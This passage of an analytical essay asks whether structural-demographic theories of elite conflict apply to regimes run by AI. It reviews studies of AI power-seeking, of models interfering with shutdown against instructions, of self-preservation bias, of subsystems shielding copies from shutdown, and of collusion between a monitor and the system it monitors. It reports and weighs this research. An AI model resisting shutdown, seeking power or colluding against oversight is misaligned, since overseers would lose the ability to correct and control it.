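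But total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly in 2026, which suggests that most of these students chose another subject rather than giving up on a degree. Switching helps only if the new subject leads to a job. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) argues that earlier automation let people move from manual to mental work, whereas AI may leave them no higher kind of work to move into. Students also have to guess which jobs will be available years ahead. An American who starts college in 2026 and goes straight on to law school will finish in 2033.

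Changing course is hardest for people in mid-career, who have already spent years on their training and may have families to support. They resemble the Chinese candidates of 1905 more than first-year students do. Retirement and students choosing other careers could absorb most of the change if AI displaces professionals slowly, but enrolment can't adjust in time if AI replaces whole professions within a few years.

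### Leverage without labour

Educated people get some of their social power from their work, so they would lose some of it if AI took that work. Turchin's comparison with horses implies this, but he treats their power as something they would keep. Air traffic controllers, for example, can put pressure on a government by striking because planes stop flying. If AI could direct the planes, the controllers would have the same skills and contacts but much less influence.

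*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to whole states. It argues that governments have served their people partly because they needed their labour, taxes and military service. States had reason to build schools when they needed skilled workers, and to grant political rights when they needed willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse to fire on their neighbours or may let someone else take power. AI could replace the workers, taxpayers and police, and help a government find and stop protests before they grew. Elections might continue, but the government would lose much of its other incentive to care about voters.

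They cite a partial precedent in rentier states, which live on oil or other resources and so depend less on their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes further, claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent a great deal of oil money on public jobs and subsidies. Governments may therefore support people whose taxes they don't need. But the Gulf monarchies have had reason to fear revolt and still rely on human soldiers, so their example doesn't show how a ruler without that fear would behave.

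Pensioners are a better counterexample. Rich democracies spend heavily on people who no longer work and will never fight, largely because pensioners vote and everyone expects to grow old. So votes and shared expectations can protect people whose labour nobody needs. We don't know whether they would still do so if almost everyone were in that position, because the officials, judges and soldiers who uphold election results have so far been human.

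Carvalho mentions Japan's samurai, a displaced elite. In 1868, samurai from a few domains led the overthrow of the shogun, the country's military ruler. The new government introduced conscription in 1873 and ended the samurai's hereditary stipends in 1876. The next year, tens of thousands of samurai rebelled in Satsuma under one of the men who had led the overthrow, and a largely conscript army defeated them in about eight months. The samurai had lost income, rank and their monopoly on arms, so they had every motive that SDT requires. The government no longer needed them as soldiers, but it still needed the peasants who replaced them. Many other samurai found work as officials, policemen and teachers, which must have made the revolt smaller.

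### During the transition and after it

Displaced elites would have more leverage while AI was taking over than under a settled AI regime, one that could run its economy, administration and security forces with almost no people. No such regime has existed, so the last column below is inference.

| Source of leverage | During the transition | In a settled AI regime |
|---|---|---|
| Work and taxes | The state still needs many people | AI supplies most output and revenue |
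| Votes | Voters can change laws and governments | Votes count only if the regime respects them |
| Property | It can pay for campaigns and replace lost salaries | It lasts only while the regime enforces ownership |
| Soldiers and police | They may refuse orders or change sides | Machines do most of their work |
| Rich allies | Rival owners may want followers | Owners may have little use for followers |

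Public opposition could also slow the transition. Fortune (2026) describes a nationwide backlash against AI data centres in the United States. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Serious unrest could interrupt that progress, because AI depends on power stations, chip factories and construction sites, and people can vote against these, go on strike at them or attack them.

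SDT predicts rising pressure during these years. In Turchin's formula, elite mobilisation potential (EMP) is inversely proportional to government jobs per head, so a government that replaces half its employees with AI doubles EMP even if nobody else loses a job. Falling relative wages would also raise mass mobilisation potential (MMP). But Turchin concedes in a comment under his essay that the number of Americans at the most rebellious ages is already declining. State fiscal distress (SFD) could rise or fall, depending on whether governments tax AI profits before they lose the income tax that workers pay.

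The most dangerous time would probably come late in the transition, when many people had lost their careers but the state still relied on human soldiers. People who expected to lose their leverage would have reason to use it early, and rulers would have reason to automate the army first. A promise of lifelong income might not calm anyone, because rulers could break it once its recipients had become harmless. This is Svolik's problem of unenforceable promises on a much larger scale. *Token Taxes* proposes taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to do so, but a later government without that incentive could repeal the tax.

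The formula does not make sense for a settled AI regime. EMP grows without limit as government jobs approach zero, which implies that a state with no human officials would be the least stable in history. This is because the formula measures how many people have a motive to fight and assumes they could do the state serious harm. Without that assumption, SDT gives no reason to expect displaced elites to bring the regime down, however angry they are.

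Their numbers might also shrink. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument that wealth ranks would freeze once AI did all the work, because nobody could rise by talent and everyone's capital would grow at the same rate. If so, fewer young people would spend years preparing for elite careers, and the surplus of trained aspirants could disappear within a generation or two. Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, doubts that even the rich would be safe, because neither shares nor guns would protect them. In that case the old elites would lose their rank too, and only people with some control over the regime's AI systems could still threaten it.

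## Would AI officials without a desire for status remove the cause of conflict?

A settled AI regime might have little to fear from lawyers and managers who had lost their careers. Its own officials matter more, because insiders removed most of the dictators in Svolik's count. An AI official might have no reason to rebel because it doesn't care about rank, or because it wants exactly what the regime wants. The most developed argument that an AI regime could last relies on shared goals, which is a much stronger assumption than a lack of ambition.

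### Officials who share the regime's goals

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim only that this is feasible, and say little about how likely it is.

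They first argue that AGI could preserve a government's aims better than writing does. Human institutions hand down their aims in writing, which loses detail, so nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought of a technology they never imagined. A government with AGI could store a whole AI mind that had spent years learning what its founders wanted, and start a fresh copy whenever a new dilemma came up. The stored mind would stay exact, because a computer that keeps several copies of the same data can use the intact ones to repair a damaged one. With copies on every continent, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

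Human officials who carry out an institution's goals also want survival, status and sex, whereas an AI official could in principle want only what its institution wants. But AI officials have to keep learning about the world, and what they learn might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting them often to a tested state, having fresher copies supervise experienced ones, and letting several copies vote. A government that feared change enough could also forbid philosophy or stop technological progress.

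Voting works well against random errors. Suppose each official has a 1 per cent chance of drifting away from its goals. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least three of five officials drift is about 1 in 100,000. But if all five are copies of one model and meet the same misleading argument, they may drift together, which would keep the chance near 1 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting only for drift that is effectively random, and rely on supervision and testing for other kinds.

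Lastly, the institution has to protect itself. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already dominates the world's economy and armed forces, so it could afford to have an AI system watch each person. In 2022, eight graphics chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and the price of computing has been falling for decades.

They divide past rebellions into two kinds. In some, soldiers or security forces joined the rebels or let them win. In others, the rebels won even though the state's supporters fought them. Loyal AI systems in every critical job would rule out the first kind, and the regime's far greater strength would make the second implausible. If they are right, an AI regime would not face the most common cause of a dictator's fall.

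The conclusion about rebellion is almost true by definition, since officials who want only what the regime wants won't overthrow it. The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can make such officials and keep them that way. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this than of the storage and protection steps. They argue that a dominant institution would have an easier task than today's AI companies, because it could settle for human-level AI and spend as long as it liked on testing. That is reasonable, but it helps only a regime that has already won, because a government with rivals could fall behind them if it took that long.

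### A world with one government

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, including threats from inside. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance and mind control became good enough.

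Bostrom defines a singleton as able to prevent internal threats, so calling an AI regime a singleton doesn't explain how it would prevent them. He also says that a singleton could contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. So a world with one government could still have factions, as long as none of them could threaten that government.

In extracts from a book chapter that Econlib (2005) published, the economist Bryan Caplan asks why totalitarian regimes were so short-lived. He points out that Hitler's Reich ended in military defeat, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Succession is the weak point because a new leader may not believe in the system. A regime can try to keep its future leaders ignorant of freer countries, but then it falls behind those countries. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*,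 Caplan thinks that news that other countries were doing much better encouraged successors to relax their rule. He therefore worries most about a world government, which would have no freer neighbours, and about any technology that solves the succession problem.

AI could be that technology, because AI officials needn't age or die. In Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, puts the risk of stable totalitarianism at below 1 per cent over roughly the next century. These estimates hardly conflict, because they cover such different periods, and both are mostly guesswork.

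Succession may matter less than Caplan suggests. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power before old age can remove them. Caplan could reply that he is explaining why regimes soften, not how long dictators last.

In answers to readers on Econlib in January 2021, Caplan also wrote that George Orwell, in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, had greatly underrated conflict between factions inside the ruling party. Caplan expected such conflict to destabilise most totalitarian regimes. On that view, a world government with an immortal ruler could still collapse if its officials fought each other.

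### The elite factor, term by term

SDT measures this kind of conflict by elite mobilisation potential:

EMP = (1/ε) × (e/s)

The formula combines elite incomes (ε) with the number of elites per government post (e/s). Turchin designed it for people, so everything in the table below about AI officials is inference.

| | Human elites | AI officials |
|---|---|---|
| Number (e) | Changes over decades through births and social mobility | Whoever runs the copies decides it |
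| Posts (s) | Cost money, and the highest are fixed in number | The regime can create or close them at will |
| Income (ε) | Falls when more elites share the surplus | They draw no private income |
| Failed candidates | Keep their education, friends and grievances | They need not continue to exist |

If the regime runs one AI copy for each post, e/s equals 1 and no official is waiting for a post. Only one of them could hold supreme command of the army, but that matters less if no official wants it for its own sake.

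Turchin's equation for elite numbers doesn't apply to AI officials. In that equation, low wages increase the number of elites because they let more commoners get rich, but AI officials don't get their jobs by getting rich. The equation also fails for the remaining humans. If AI did nearly all the work and the relative wage w fell towards zero, the term (w0 − w)/w would grow without limit. The equation would then have almost everyone join the elite at once, even though people without wages or capital would become poor.

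The last row of the table shows the biggest difference from human history. Hong Xiuquan failed his examinations four times and went on to lead the Taiping Rebellion. If a government tests five AI systems for a post and chooses one, it can delete or store the other four, so they can't form a counter-elite. Finnveden and colleagues note that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems may also matter morally.

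Income is where the formula breaks down. Imagine a country of 10 million people with 100,000 AI officials in 100,000 posts, so that e and s are both 0.01. Human workers still receive half of the country's output. There are at least three ways to calculate EMP:

| How one treats the AI officials | EMP |
|---|---|
| They are tools, and the country has no human elite | 0 |
| They are elites who share the surplus as human elites do | 0.02 |
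| They are elites with no income | Infinite |

The middle figure doubles if the government doubles both the officials and the posts, because each official's share of the surplus would halve and the formula counts that as a grievance, even if none of them wants money. A low ε is dangerous only because human elites mind being poorer than they expected. For officials who don't mind, the income term should be removed, leaving e/s. That ratio matters only if there are spare candidates who want the posts.

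### Why a zero proves nothing

On the reading most favourable to the regime, the elite factor (EMP) is zero, which makes the Political Stress Indicator (PSI) zero even if the population is starving and the government is bankrupt. This flaw hardly matters for human societies, which all have some elites, but in an AI regime the elite factor might disappear.

The result comes from Turchin's assumption that the index's components should be multiplied. Stachowiak and Pasek call the equation a good starting place for a phenomenon that has no fundamental theory yet. The result is odd, as the version fitted to Chile shows. That version raises EMP to the power of 0.07, so cutting elite pressure to a hundredth of its former level lowers the index by only 28 per cent, but cutting it to zero makes the index zero. No evidence from Chile or anywhere else supports such a drop, because nobody has observed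 a state without elites.

SDT gives some reason to expect a benefit from removing elite competition, since popular revolts seldom bring down a state when its elites are united. But that argument applies only to revolts, not to threats from a foreign power with equally good AI. The PSI omits outside influences, as Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge, and it also omits technical failures. If every official is a copy of the same model, they may all have the same fault, whereas human officials tend to make different mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about protecting the regime, because a hack might do worldwide damage where power is highly centralised.

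Bad decisions are another danger. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how dictatorships come to make disastrous choices, such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union or Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. Repression protects the dictator for the moment but makes losing power worse for him. He therefore appoints people more for loyalty and less for competence, and his decisions get worse.

AI officials could be both loyal and competent, which would remove that trade-off. But in these disasters, subordinates who knew better also had no chance to stop the decision. Perfectly obedient AI officials would make this worse, because human officials can at least delay a ruinous order, leak it or carry it out badly. A regime could let its AI officials refuse some orders, but it would then depend on their judgement about which ones to refuse, and would lose some of the obedience that was supposed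 to make it safe.

### Do AI systems want status or power?

The argument so far assumes that AI officials have no ambition. Testing this requires separating two motives: wanting power for its own sake, as a courtier may want a title, and wanting it only to complete a task, as an engineer may want a larger staff to finish a bridge. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests AI models for both. It asks them multiple-choice questions about power without giving them a task, so any preference must be for power itself. Separately, it gives them a task and checks whether they seek power to complete it.

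An AI official with no interest in rank could still want resources and a secure position in order to do its job. A system that runs the railways can run them better with a larger budget and more computing power, and can't run them at all after someone replaces it. Structural-demographic theory's account of elites depends heavily on the desire for status. AI officials that care only about doing their jobs won't envy each other's titles, but they may still resist a budget cut.

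Current models rarely seek power in tests. *SysAdmin* (2026) gave leading models access to a computer system and looked for behaviour like acquiring resources, increasing their own autonomy or protecting themselves. An AI judge found power-seeking in 1.82 per cent of tasks, before any correction for the judge's errors. The researchers also told one model to seek power to check that the test could detect it.

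A power-seeking rate of 1.82 per cent is low for a chatbot but perhaps not for a government. If 100,000 AI officials each did 100 tasks a day, there would be about 182,000 cases of power-seeking a day. This is only an illustration, because the tests weren't a sample of government work and most cases might be trivial. But the safety of such a regime would depend on catching the serious cases, and on whether their effects accumulated.

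The evidence on whether AI models resist shutdown is disputed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen models a list of problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. *Existential Indifference* (2026) emphasises that several models interfered with the shutdown to finish the task, despite instructions not to, in up to 97 per cent of trials under some conditions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replies that the interference came largely from one model, Grok 4, and that most of the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

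The sceptical reading seems fairer to AI models in general, but a regime that ran on copies of one model would have to worry about that model, however the average model behaves. The models apparently resisted in order to finish a task, which fits the engineer's motive and doesn't require any attachment to life or rank. Most of these results are for models from 2025, so later models may resist at different rates.

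*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests something closer to competition for office. According to *Existential Indifference*, a model has to judge whether a new system should replace an old one, and it is the current system in one version and the candidate in the other. The model counts as biased if it invents costs of switching when it would be replaced but dismisses equivalent costs when it would be the replacement. People who hold office reason this way too. However, the test measures what a model argues, and a biased argument is much less dangerous than a refusal to leave office.

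A model's attitude to its own survival also depends on how people train it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models deliberately trained on short examples that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving. In one test, a model working as a university help-desk assistant during an account migration argued for keeping itself running. A judge scored its self-preservation at 8 out of 10, though it didn't refuse or deceive anyone. Developers might be able to leave out a motive that comes from training, but they would have to notice it first.

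There is less evidence about status itself. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) suggests that models may seek status to some extent because they learn from human writing, which is full of rank and deference. It studies what happens when models meet and learn each other's credentials, and warns that they could put their relative standing ahead of a shared goal. But a model that defers to another with better credentials may not want that standing for itself, since it could copy human manners without the ambition behind them.

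Even if AI officials were proven to have no ambition, those with different goals might still form factions and come into conflict. Any humans who remained in charge would also keep their own ambitions.

### The ruler's family and advisers

If the AI officials are loyal to a human dictator, he no longer needs generals or police chiefs, so most of the posts that human elites used to fight over disappear. But someone must still be able to give the AI officials orders, and that position would be more powerful than any earlier office. The dictator's relatives, advisers and engineers may all compete for it. No such court has existed, so this is an inference from human ones.

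The PSI would not register this contest, even though ten courtiers are enough for a palace coup. In a country of 10 million, they are one person in a million, compared with 1 in 100 for the elite in the earlier examples. EMP depends on the square of the elite share, so with the other terms unchanged it would be a hundred million times smaller.

Svolik's problem of unenforceable promises could become worse. A dictator with an AI army would be an established autocrat from the start, because his allies could no longer threaten to replace him. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people with different aims could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise between them. An AI army could then obey an agreement between the ruler and his allies instead of the ruler alone. This would work only if each side could check what the systems were loyal to. The allies would have to check before the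 army was ready, since afterwards they could not make the ruler allow it.

*Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2011) examines 258 non-monarchical autocrats since the Second World War. Where no party had experience of choosing a ruler, the regime's elites accepted the ruler's son, apparently to avoid a struggle over the leadership. Where the ruler had risen through a party, his successor usually came from it. An AI regime with no party therefore seems likely to pass power within the ruler's family. But the elites outside the family who used to support the son would have lost their importance, so a sibling who disputed his claim would have fewer people to win over.

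Without such support, force or trickery might decide the matter. Torigian (2023) argues in *A Hard Act to Follow* that prestige, manipulation and coercion shaped the struggles after the deaths of Stalin and Mao more than the merits of anyone's reforms did. Prestige mattered partly because soldiers and party veterans had to choose whom to follow. AI officials would follow whomever their instructions named, so rivals would fight over the instructions.

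A ruler might try to avoid a succession. 80,000 Hours describes how a dictator could leave the army and the surveillance system to an AI that kept pursuing his goals after his death. He might also use AI to find ways to extend his life. Both plans would disinherit his family. Primogeniture seems to have protected European kings partly because the eldest son could expect to rule if he waited. An heir who will never rule has much less reason to wait, and his best time to move against the ruler is before the arrangement becomes permanent.

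The AI officials' lack of ambition would not protect against such an heir. If they obey whoever has the authority to command them, they will serve a usurper as faithfully as they served his father. The ruler could instruct them to reject anyone who took power by force, but then they would be deciding who the rightful ruler was.

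## Could competing AI subsystems form factions of their own?

An AI regime would probably divide its work among many subsystems, and these could come into conflict even if none of them cared about rank. A faction needs members who want something that outsiders don't and who have enough power to help each other or obstruct the rest. It can form without ambition or a surplus of candidates for high positions. Several mathematical models of human politics assume about as little and still produce repeated crises. These models were designed to describe people, so applying them to AI subsystems is inference.

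### Crises among a fixed number of elites

*Circulation of Elites in an Adaptive Network Model* (Jochim and Bornholdt, 2025) simulates an upper class of 10,000 people. Each person has only a political orientation and some links to other people. A link from Anna to Ben means Anna depends on Ben, so Ben has power over her.

The computer picks a person at random, say Anna, and then one of the people she depends on, say Ben. If their orientations differ, Ben removes Anna and all her links, and replaces her with a newcomer who shares his orientation and depends on him. If their orientations match, a randomly chosen third person becomes dependent on Ben. People with many dependants are more likely to be picked for Ben's role, so they tend to gain even more dependants. Occasionally, someone adopts an orientation that nobody has held before, or a new link appears between two random people.

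After a while, a few very powerful people hold the class together by surrounding themselves with dependants who share their orientation. A crisis begins when some of these powerful people lose their positions. Even the most powerful depend on somebody, and a much weaker person with the right connection can remove them. Another orientation may then take over immediately, or the class may stay divided for a long time. Orientations among the ten most powerful people often change before those of the rest of the class, which gives some warning.

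If new orientations appear too often, no group ever gets a majority. Jochim and Bornholdt give a rough equation for this:

g = 1 − α/r

Here g is the share of people who hold the most common orientation, α is the rate at which people adopt new orientations, and r is the rate at which the powerful replace those who disagree with them. If α is half of r, the largest group has half the population. If α equals r, no group is dominant. If α is zero, a single orientation persists and the conflict ends.

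That peaceful outcome follows almost directly from the rules, because people who agree never fight in this model, so it isn't evidence that shared goals would keep an AI regime peaceful. The more useful result is that crises recur even though the number of elites never changes. The model has no mechanism for elite overproduction, though adding one is suggested as a future extension.

Jochim and Bornholdt (2026), in *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics*, get similar crises without any agent removing another. Most of their simulations use a grid of 2,500 agents. An agent looks at a random neighbour's opinion and adopts it with a probability equal to the share of the whole population that holds it. Agents never return to an opinion they have given up, and one new opinion enters every round.

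Rare opinions seldom spread, so each new opinion has few holders at first. Together, the new opinions still shrink the majority, until one of them has enough holders to spread quickly and take over. The old opinion can't recover, because everyone who left it refuses to return. Without new opinions, the first one would last forever.

Comparing the model with records of political violence gave mixed results. In China and the United States, violent periods tended to follow one another, but in the European records this pattern was mostly weak or absent. Violence in China fell in a roughly straight line after its peaks, as the model predicts, but a curve fits the decline in the United States better. Many processes speed up and then die down, so even the Chinese match is only modest evidence for the model.

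AI subsystems might not follow the rule about old opinions, because restoring a subsystem from a stored copy would bring back its old goals. This could be a strong defence against takeovers if whoever controlled the stored copies still held the old goals.

The agents in these two models follow fixed rules and have no interests to defend. Lawson and Oak (2018), in *Inequality, unrest and the failure of states*, let factions work out whether the existing order is worth accepting. All factions have the same resources. Those that accept the order pay into a common pool and share it out in proportion to their power. A faction that rebels keeps its own resources, minus a cost w, and gains power. With two factions, the weaker one accepts the order only if its share of power, p, is large enough:

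p > 1/2 − w

For example, if each faction contributes 50 units and would lose 10 by rebelling, the weaker one rebels once it receives less than 40 from the pool. This eventually happens because the more powerful faction receives more from the pool, which increases its power further.

With more factions, one rebellion can cause others. Suppose three factions each put 33.3 units into a pool, which is divided in proportion to their power. They hold 42, 30 and 28 per cent of the power, and a faction that rebels takes back its contribution but loses 5 units, leaving it with 28.3. The weakest faction gets only 28 units from the pool, so it rebels. The middle faction had no reason to rebel while it received 30 units, but its share of the remaining 66.7 units would be only 27.8, so it rebels too.

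Lawson and Oak conclude that a state is least stable when its leader is most powerful. Rebellion evens out the power until accepting the order is worthwhile again, and the cycle repeats. They acknowledge that real rulers have other options, such as crushing rebels early or limiting their own power. They also illustrate the model with historical cases instead of testing it. The model may still apply to AI subsystems, because its factions want only resources and subsystems would also need resources to do their jobs.

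### Two subsystems and a fixed supply of computing power

Suppose one subsystem runs a country's railways and another runs its hospitals. Neither has rank as a goal, but each could do its job better with more computing power, and the supply is fixed at 100 units. They could agree on a division, or each could try to lock the other out of the data centres. The railway system would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a fight, which would permanently destroy 20 units and leave the winner with the other 80.

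On average, a fight would give the railway system 48 units (60 per cent of 80) and the hospital system 32. Any division that gives the railways between 48 and 68 units is at least as good for both as fighting, so they could split the supply equally. In general, let S be the supply, c the amount a fight destroys, and p the railway system's chance of winning. The railway system will accept p(S − c) or more, and the hospital system (1 − p)(S − c) or more. These minimums add up to S − c, which is less than S, so whenever fighting destroys something, some bargain is better for both. The political scientist James Fearon used this reasoning in 1995 to ask why states ever go to war.

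The argument assumes that each extra unit is equally useful. If each system needed 60 units to work at all, no division of 100 would give both enough, though they might take turns.

Bargaining becomes harder if the railway system can hide its strength. Suppose it may have a secret way into the data centres that raises its chance of winning to 90 per cent. It would then expect 72 units from a fight and refuse anything less. The hospital system has to make a single offer without knowing whether the secret way exists:

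| Offer to the railway system | If there is no secret way in | If there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 48 units | It accepts, and the hospitals keep 52 | It fights, and the hospitals get 8 on average |
| 72 units | It accepts, and the hospitals keep 28 | It accepts, and the hospitals keep 28 |

If the hospital system thinks the chance of a secret way in is 25 per cent, the low offer gives it 41 units on average and the high offer 28. It therefore makes the low offer, which one time in four leads to a fight that a better-informed offer would have prevented. The low offer remains the better choice until the chance of a secret way in reaches about 55 per cent. The railway system can't solve the problem just by announcing its strength, because a weak system would gain by making the same claim.

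Two systems can end up fighting because promises between them can't be enforced, even when neither hides anything. Suppose both know that an upgrade next year will raise the railway system's chance of winning a fight from 60 to 90 per cent, and both care about the next ten years. By fighting now, the hospital system can expect 32 units a year, or 320 over the ten years. If it waits, the railway system can cut its share to 8 units a year after the upgrade, because the hospital system could expect no more than that from fighting then. Even if the hospital system received all 100 units in the first year, it would get only 172 over the ten years.

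Both systems would do better if the railway system took 55 units a year for the whole decade. But once it had the upgrade, it could break a promise to take only 55, and it would have a reason to, because its task is to improve the trains and more computing power would help it do that. This is Svolik's power-sharing problem without a dictator. The two systems could avoid the fight if an outsider enforced the promise, or if the railway system gave up the upgrade.

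### When the number of subsystems grows

If a central government creates every AI subsystem and can switch any of them off, a shortage of computing power is only a budgeting problem, and competition over it is ordinary rivalry. The shortage still resembles elite overproduction in that adding subsystems to a fixed supply lowers the average share, much as elite incomes fall in structural-demographic theory (SDT) when the number of elites grows. For example, if 100 units are divided equally, two subsystems get 50 each, while ten get 10 each.

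The resemblance to elite overproduction is closer if subsystems can create others. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI systems are easy to duplicate. An AI that runs a railway might start copies of itself to plan timetables and repairs, and each copy would need computing power. If it could also protect its copies from shutdown, they could come to need more computing power than was available, without anyone having planned it. The copies would be a little like the younger sons of noble families, although they would compete for resources rather than honours.

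Larger numbers can make cooperation harder in other ways. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), selfish strategies came to dominate every game when the agents played in groups of 64, but cooperative strategies remained common in two of the games when the groups had four agents. This is probably because a small group sometimes consists entirely of cooperators, who do so well that others adopt their strategy.

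In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models repeatedly decide whether to use a resource, and varied how many of them it could serve at once from one to six. When it could serve fewer than about half, agents that differed from one another and learned from experience overloaded it more often than identical agents that chose at random. When it could serve clearly more than half, the learning agents almost never overloaded it.

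In the most elaborate version, the agents also sorted themselves into "tribes". Johnson programmed the rule by which they joined and left, so this isn't evidence that AI agents form factions on their own. He also reports that some tribe members won 84 per cent of rounds when the resource could serve only one agent. But the resource was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of those rounds, and holding back then counted as a win, so most of these wins came from going without the resource.

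### Reasons for unity and for division

AI officials would have little to fight over if they all wanted exactly what the regime wants, as *AGI and Lock-in* imagines. But a goal such as serving the country doesn't determine how much hospitals should get. Developers would probably train each subsystem for its own task, perhaps at different companies, so one that has learned to save patients may give less weight to keeping trains on time than the regime intended.

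Even subsystems with the same goal can fail to work together. Two subsystems might have seen different data, for example, and so disagree about which division of computing power would do the most good. Hammond and colleagues call such failures "miscoordination" and reserve the word "conflict" for agents with different goals.

A regime could avoid separate training by using copies of one model everywhere. The copies would start with the same goals, though these could still drift apart without regular resets. Their similar thinking might also cause problems. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had four agents decide independently whether to request a resource that could serve only two of them. Groups of large models overloaded it in 72.5 per cent of rounds and groups of small models in 53.8 per cent, compared with an expected 31.25 per cent if the agents had tossed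 coins.

Mori and Johnson suggest that capable models reason alike and therefore all make requests at the same time, but their data only weakly support this. In a related test with three agents, choices were barely correlated, and the worst groups were those told to be optimistic, whose members made a request in about nine rounds out of ten. The "tribes" in this study are just statistical clusters of agents with similar habits. The agents could not communicate, so they could hardly have formed factions.

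Verifiable commitments would help with both problems in the computing example. AI systems might be able to inspect each other's code or run each other in simulation, which people can't do with one another, and Hammond and colleagues list this kind of transparency as a promising research direction. The hospital system could then check whether the railway system had a secret way into the data centres and whether it would keep its promise after the upgrade. However, nobody can yet reliably read a large model's goals from its inner workings, and an inspection is of little use if someone replaces the system the next day.

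An AI subsystem that doesn't resist being replaced may still try to influence what replaces it. For example, a subsystem that runs the railways has a reason to influence its successor's training if the successor would otherwise value trains less. Orientations spread this way in the 2025 model of elite circulation, because the winner of each clash chooses the newcomer. A regime that let subsystems train their own successors would give them the means to build factions.

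A central allocator could prevent fights between subsystems by assigning computing power and cutting off any subsystem that disobeyed. This would work as long as the allocator didn't depend on the subsystems it governed. But the allocator would need electricity, data centres and honest reports of what each subsystem required. Every subsystem would also gain by influencing the allocator's decisions, so they might end up competing to control it.

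A ruler might not want the subsystems to be too united, either. Suppose one subsystem commands the army and another monitors it. If they work together against the ruler, he has no independent check on either. Hammond and colleagues call this kind of unwanted cooperation collusion. Measures that help subsystems trust each other, such as inspecting each other's code, could also make collusion easier.

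### Experiments with groups of language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether AI agents settle on shared habits without a leader. Most of their groups had 24 agents, all running on the same language model. In each interaction, two agents chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five interactions, and their instructions didn't mention a larger group. The groups still came to use a single letter, and this also happened with 200 agents.

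The researchers then took groups that had settled on one of two letters and added agents that always chose the other. The share of these committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. At 2 per cent, a single agent converted a group of 48. If a regime ran on copies of one model, the danger from a small committed faction would depend heavily on the model. But the agents in the experiment had nothing to gain or lose from either letter, whereas a subsystem that gave up computing power would do its job less well.

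Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be repeating what they learned about such games in training. When they described the game to a range of models, most recognised it as a coordination game. Flint Ashery and colleagues, in their *Reply* (2025), answer that the models believed they had only one partner, and that a memorised rule of sticking to a successful letter can't explain how a minority can overturn the group's choice. The second point seems right. For a regime, it would also matter more whether its subsystems conformed to one another than where they had learned to do so.

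The agents in that experiment were not divided into sides. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, came closer to testing for factions. They gave groups of 9 to 25 agents, drawn from up to five model families, a common task such as electing a leader with at least 75 per cent of the votes. Each group succeeded or failed as a whole, and no agent gained by supporting its own family.

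When agents could see labels naming each other's model family, the groups split along those labels in all 24 experiments. No such split appeared in the 12 experiments without labels. The camps formed around the labels even when the researchers had made them false by shuffling them. True labels lowered the average success rate from 96 to 81 per cent, and the groups needed about 30 per cent more rounds to decide.

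This is good evidence that a shared goal doesn't guarantee unity. However, a "camp" here means only that agents with the same label tended to adopt each other's choices. Agents electing a leader may rely on the label because they know almost nothing else about the candidates. That can't be the whole explanation, since a similar split appeared when agents worked on difficult science questions.

Newer models seem less likely to take sides because of a label. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, ran about 4,400 small societies, most of them with eight agents in two arbitrary groups. After sharing out points for ten rounds, each agent divided ten points among itself, a member of its own group and a member of the other group. In a typical model, the label alone gave the agent's own group an advantage of about 2 points. The history of earlier rounds added another 3.5 to 8 points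 in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. But GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 treated both groups almost equally.

Chen also gave agents invented histories. When the history showed equal treatment, favouritism nearly disappeared in all fifteen OpenAI models, and when it showed agents favouring the other group, favouritism reversed. Even GPT-6 Astra responded strongly to a history in which the groups were polarised. So the newest models may not start a faction over a label, but they might join one that others started. The results for some smaller models depended heavily on wording, and history had no effect on one of them when Chen rewrote the instructions in plain prose.

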